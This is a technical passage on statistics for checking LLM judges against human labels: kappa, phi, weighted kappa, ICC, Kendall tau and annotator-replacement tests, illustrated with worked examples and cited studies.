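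## Agreement with human labels

Researchers need human labels to correct a judge's average and to decide whether to use the judge at all. They usually have people label a sample of answers and then measure how closely the judge matches those labels. The measured agreement depends on the judge, the output format and the statistic, and it is only as reliable as the human labels.

### Verdicts

In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, people and a judge each give 100 yes-or-no labels.

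| | Judge: yes | Judge: no |
|---|---|---|
| People: yes | 40 | 10 |
| People: no | 20 | 30 |

Accuracy is the share of matching labels, here (40 + 30)/100, or 0.70. Some matches would occur by chance. People say yes to 50% of the items and the judge to 60%, so unrelated labels would both be yes on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of items and both be no on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Cohen's κ removes this chance agreement of 50%:

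> κ = (accuracy − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)
>
> = (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of labels when yes is 1 and no is 0. The numbers under the root are the row and column totals:

> φ = (40 × 30 − 10 × 20)/√(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) ≈ 0.41

φ is at least as large as κ whenever agreement is better than chance, and the two are equal when the judge says yes as often as people do. The gap between them therefore reflects the difference in yes rates, which is small here.

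Accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose people say yes to only 10 of 100 items, and the judge says yes to 5 of those 10 and no others. Accuracy is 0.95, but chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, so κ is 0.09/0.14, or 0.64 (φ is 0.69). A judge that always said no would have an accuracy of 0.90 and a κ of 0, and its φ would be undefined because its labels never vary. The two judges differ by only five points in accuracy, although the first finds half of the rare cases and the second finds none.

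κ can also be well below the accuracy when neither label is rare. With yes-or-no labels that are equally common, 80% agreement gives a κ of 0.60. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, cites one with 80% agreement and a κ of 0.59, and attributes the difference to a dominant category, though a difference of that size can occur without one.

Like accuracy, κ and φ don't show whether a judge is lenient or strict, so an evaluator still needs the four counts.

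### Five names for one number

On yes-or-no data, φ equals Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's τ_b and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Pearson's correlation and the Matthews coefficient reduce to the formula for φ. Spearman's replaces the labels with ranks, which only changes 0 and 1 to two other numbers in the same order and so doesn't affect the correlation. The numerator of Kendall's τ_b is the number of pairs of items that the judge and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders. In the table above, this is 40 × 30 − 10 × 20 = 1,000, the same as the numerator of φ.

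A paper that lists three of these coefficients for a set of verdicts has therefore reported one result three times. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against this, but their survey of 24 judge papers doesn't suggest that it is common. The papers that report several correlations mostly do so for graded scores, where the coefficients differ.

### Several criteria at once

When a judge grades answers against a checklist, κ can depend heavily on whether the evaluator computes it separately for each criterion or pools the labels. Suppose human labelers say that 80% of answers meet criterion A and 5% meet criterion B. A judge that always says yes to A and no to B, whatever the answer, has a κ of 0 on each criterion. But if the evaluator pools 100 labels for each criterion, the same judge agrees with the human labels on 175 of 200, chance agreement is 50%, and κ is 0.75. The pooled κ is high only because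 the judge's fixed verdicts match the more common label for each criterion.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports this effect in agreement between people, where pooling the criteria gave a higher κ than averaging their separate values. An overall κ can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users with signs of psychosis, three judges had overall κ values of 0.56 to 0.75, but κ on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

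κ is undefined for a criterion when people and the judge both say yes every time, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) records such cases as 0, while Rao and Callison-Burch recommend marking them as not available and giving the counts. The second practice is safer because a zero counts against the judge even though it agreed with people every time. If eight criteria have a κ of 0.80 and two have an undefined κ, entering zeros lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.64.

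### Judges that abstain

When a judge or a person is allowed to answer "cannot assess", the evaluator must decide how to handle those labels. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with 100 items.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| People: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| People: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There are three common ways to score this table, and each answers a different question.

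| Treatment | Question | Items | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out every abstention | Do they agree when both decide? | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count abstentions as "not met" | Do they agree on what is clearly met? | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep three labels | Do they also agree on what can't be assessed? | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Leaving out abstentions gives the highest figures here, and a judge could raise them further by abstaining on hard items. The figures represent all the items only if abstentions are unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely. An evaluator using this method should also report coverage, the share of items that both sides decided (70% here). Counting abstentions as "not met" hides the difference between a judge that found a fault and one that found too little information. The three-label κ treats "cannot assess" as equally far from the other two labels, and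 different distances would give a different value.

### Graded scores

On a five-point scale, exact agreement and ordinary κ treat a 4 in place of a 5 as harshly as a 1 in place of a 5. Weighted κ uses the size of each disagreement:

> weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weighting measures disagreement by the distance between two scores. Quadratic weighting squares that distance, so large errors count for much more.

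The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores into parts. The version for absolute agreement is:

> ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Another version, for consistency, leaves the variance between raters out of the formula.

A judge that always scores one point too high shows how these statistics differ. Suppose people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

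| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Ordinary κ | −0.23 |
| Linear weighted κ | 0.33 |
| Quadratic weighted κ | 0.71 |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC for consistency | 1 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations | 1 |

The judge's scores differ from the human scores by 1 point on average, and would differ by 1.5 if the scores were paired at random, so linearly weighted κ is 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. Quadratically weighted κ uses the squared gaps, which average 1 for the actual pairs and 3.5 for random pairs, so it is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. The ICC is the variance between answers (1.67) divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between raters (0.5), which gives 1.67/2.17, or 0.77.

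The correlations and the consistency ICC are unaffected by a constant offset between judge and human scores. That is acceptable if the scores are only used to rank answers, but not if answers need a 4 to pass. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average absolute difference between judge and human grades alongside the correlations. It also reports κ for the pass/fail decision, since a judge can follow human grades closely and still disagree at the pass mark. It uses the ICC only for the human reviewers, to measure the reliability of a single reviewer and of the reviewers' average.

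### The same judge in two formats

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compared an LLM judge with human experts on both a yes-or-no label and a five-level one. AI agents in the study proposed formulas for scientific data, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each formula passed a list of validity checks, such as never giving a negative mass. In a separate test, it scored how much of a hidden formula's structure an agent had recovered as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Five experts labelled 135 submissions of each kind.

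| Label | Labels compared | Exact agreement | κ | κ between pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (yes or no) | 892 | 92% | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure (five levels) | 135 | 66.7% | 0.84 (quadratic) | 0.74–0.90 |

The judge's exact agreement with the experts was much lower on structure, but five levels offer more ways to disagree, and 98.5% of its structure scores were within one level of the experts'. Raw agreement therefore can't show which judgement is more reliable when the two formats have different numbers of labels.

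The two κ values aren't directly comparable either. Quadratic weighting gives the structure scores a lot of credit for near misses but makes no difference to yes-or-no labels. If the levels were about equally common, the unweighted κ for structure would be between 0.55 and 0.6. Neither the weighted nor the unweighted value is the correct one, because they use different definitions of a serious error. Each κ is more informative when compared with the agreement between experts on the same task. The judge did about as well as the average pair of experts on structure (0.84 for both) and slightly worse on validity (0.82, compared with 0.87).

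Huang and colleagues sampled evenly across the judge's output levels. This makes κ easier to estimate at every level, but these figures don't describe agreement on a typical batch of submissions.

### Rankings and tied items

Kendall's τ exists in versions that treat ties differently, and the choice can reverse a comparison between formats. Gondara and colleagues give an example with three answers whose true order is a, b, c. A judge that returns verdicts accepts a and b and rejects c. Of the three pairs, it gets a–c and b–c right and leaves a–b tied. Let C be the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order:

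> τ_a = (C − D) / all pairs = 2/3 ≈ 0.67
>
> τ_b = (C − D) / √(pairs the judge doesn't tie × pairs the reference doesn't tie) = 2/√(2 × 3) ≈ 0.82

Software that has to choose one answer will break the tie at random and pick *a* only half the time. The random choice produces the correct order half the time, for a τ of 1, and *b*, *a*, *c* the other half, for a τ of 1/3. τ_a accounts for this because it equals the average, 2/3.

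τ_b is higher because it divides by a smaller number when the judge ties more pairs. Adding a fourth answer, d, at the bottom shows how this favors coarse formats. A verdict that accepts a and b and rejects c and d orders four of the six pairs correctly and ties the other two. A graded judge that ranks them a, b, d, c gets five pairs right and one wrong. Both have a τ_a of 0.67, but τ_b is 0.82 for the verdict and 0.67 for the graded scores, even though the graded judge always picks the best answer and the verdict picks it half the time.

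τ_b and τ_a also moved in opposite directions in Gondara and colleagues' comparison of formats, which used GPT-4's scores as the reference. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, τ_b fell from 0.55 with verdicts to 0.53 with scores from 1 to 5 and 0.52 with scores from 0 to 100. τ_a rose from 0.22 to 0.34 and 0.38, and the judge also picked the best response more often. An evaluator who only needs the best response can count how often the judge picks it.

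Ties cause a similar problem for preference labels. Suppose people choose a winner in 80 of 100 pairs and call the other 20 ties, while the judge never declares a tie and matches 64 of the human choices. Its agreement is 80% if the evaluator excludes the pairs people called ties and 64% if the evaluator includes them.

### People as the standard

A κ of 0.75 could be poor if people almost always agree on the task and excellent if they often disagree, so a judge's agreement with people is usually compared with people's agreement with each other. For example, in *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents review software designs, two human reviewers independently labelled 852 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did the same three times.

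| Comparison | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the other | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| One LLM judgement with one reviewer (average) | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Majority of nine LLM judgements with the first reviewer | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Majority of nine LLM judgements with the second reviewer | 89.7% | 0.74 |

The majority of the nine LLM judgements also matched the reviewers on 95.8% of the 763 criteria where the two reviewers agreed. Those criteria were probably easier, which partly explains the high figure. On the other 89, the published percentages imply that the LLM majority matched the first reviewer about 56 times and the second about 33 times, but the data don't show which reviewer was right.

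Agreement between people is a useful benchmark for a judge, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose each person labels 90% of yes-or-no items correctly and their mistakes are independent. Two people will agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²), while a perfect judge will agree with each of them on 90%. So a judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with one another may be more accurate than they are.

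A judge's agreement with people can be compared fairly with people's agreement with each other only if both are measured against the same kind of label, either one person's or a majority vote. In the same example, a judge that is also right 90% of the time will agree with one person on 82% of items but with the majority vote of five people on 89%, because the vote removes most individual mistakes. Huang and colleagues compared their judge with a vote of five experts but compared the experts only with each other, which made the judge look somewhat better. They also report a κ of 0.66 to 0.88 between the judge and each expert separately.

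*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by calculating each judge's κ with each of three annotators and averaging the results. It tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers, scored 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. The annotators' average κ with one another was 0.801. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those passed a test based on κ. The other nine gave scores that tended to rise and fall with the human scores but didn't match them closely enough to pass, which the correlation alone would not have shown.

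The κ test required a judge to score no more than one standard deviation below the human average. That standard deviation came from only three values, one for each pair of annotators, so the cutoff is not very precise. Four judges, including Mixtral 8x22B and Gemma 3 27B, scored more than one standard deviation above the average. Han and colleagues note that these judges may be more reliable or may be oversimplifying difficult cases.

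People don't always agree with themselves either. In the drug discovery study, annotators who saw the same question twice gave the same label 82% of the time, with a weighted κ of 0.69. Part of a judge's disagreement with such labels is therefore due to the annotators' inconsistency.

### More than one reasonable label

Two labels can differ without either being a mistake, because a comment can be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. A careful rater may consider both labels reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the instructions force that rater to choose one.

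Suppose 30 of 100 comments can reasonably be read as either toxic or harmless, and people who must choose one label mark all 30 "not toxic". Judge X identifies only the harmless reading and also labels them "not toxic". Judge Y identifies both readings but outputs "toxic" when allowed only one label. If both judges match the human labels on the other 70 comments, X has 100% agreement and Y has 70%. But a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably be called toxic should prefer Y, because X would miss all 30. Forced-choice labels can't reveal this advantage because they don't record which other labels a rater would have accepted.

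Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on 11 rating tasks. On one toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with humans' forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers allowed for several acceptable labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude was 30% worse at matching human decisions about which comments were toxic.

This result relies partly on assumptions about the human labels. The researchers prompted the judges to give every reasonable label, but the human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed various probabilities that a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. This probability varied widely among the judges, from 0.10 to 0.53 on one fluency task, so it plausibly differs between people and judges too. The 30% figure depends on the size of that difference, which nobody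 measured.

The best remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every reasonable label. For existing datasets, about 100 items labelled both ways, with one forced choice and with every reasonable label, were enough in their tests to correct most of the problem. If only forced choices are available, they suggest comparing the full distribution of human labels with that of the judge's labels over repeated runs, because a majority vote discards the minority's choices.

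### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

None of these statistics has a natural passing mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Set aside one annotator and compare that person's label on each item with the labels of the remaining annotators. Do the same for the judge.
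2. Count how often the judge is at least as close to the others as the person is, and how often the person is at least as close as the judge.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε, that allows for the higher cost of human labels.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

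The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, and this choice can decide the result. Suppose the judge is closer on 10 of 100 items, the person is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.85 and the person's is 0.90. With a margin of 0.2 the judge wins clearly (p ≈ 0.002), but with a margin of 0.1 it doesn't (p ≈ 0.16). The same counts would therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. A judge that passes is good enough for its price, but not necessarily as good as a person.

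In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with six models from 2024, at least one model passed the test on nine of ten datasets with some prompt. Within the dataset of skin lesion photographs, every model tested passed on features involving color but struggled with shape. The researchers prove that the ideal judge under this test always returns the annotators' majority vote (or their average, for numerical scores), so a judge scores worse for being right when most annotators are wrong.

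The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement among the three labels before and after the replacement. The judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance variation in the sample. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by up to 0.04.

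The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of up to five prompting methods, though some of the extra passes may be luck, since each judge had several attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets with at least one method, and no model passed on the other four. One image dataset had independently known labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

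When people hardly agree, a judge that guesses can pass the test. Replacing one of three labels with a random one leaves only one of the three pairs of labels fully human, so agreement falls to about a third of its former level. If human agreement was 0.30, the loss is 0.20, far above the permitted 0.07. But if it was only 0.05, the loss is about 0.03, which is below the permitted 0.095. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

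### What a validation report should state

For any format, readers need to know the judge model and prompt, how the evaluator chose the items, how many people labelled each one, and what instructions those people had. The report should use the same statistic for agreement between people and agreement with the judge. It should also give an uncertainty interval that treats all the labels on one answer as a group, because a single misreading can affect several criteria, and counting those labels as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The table lists what else each format needs, drawing partly on Rao and Callison-Burch's checklist.

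| Format | What to state |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The four counts, accuracy and κ; at most one of φ and its four equivalents |
| Verdict with abstention | The full table of counts, the coverage, and the treatment of abstentions |
| Graded score | The scale and its labels, the average difference from human scores, weighted κ with its weighting, and a rank correlation |
| Score used for selection | How often top scores tie, how the software breaks ties, how often it picks the best answer, and τ_a |
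| Preference | How people and the judge could declare ties, agreement with and without ties, and results for both orders of the answers |
| Checklist | The counts for each criterion, the rule for combining them, and whether κ is pooled, averaged or based on the final result |
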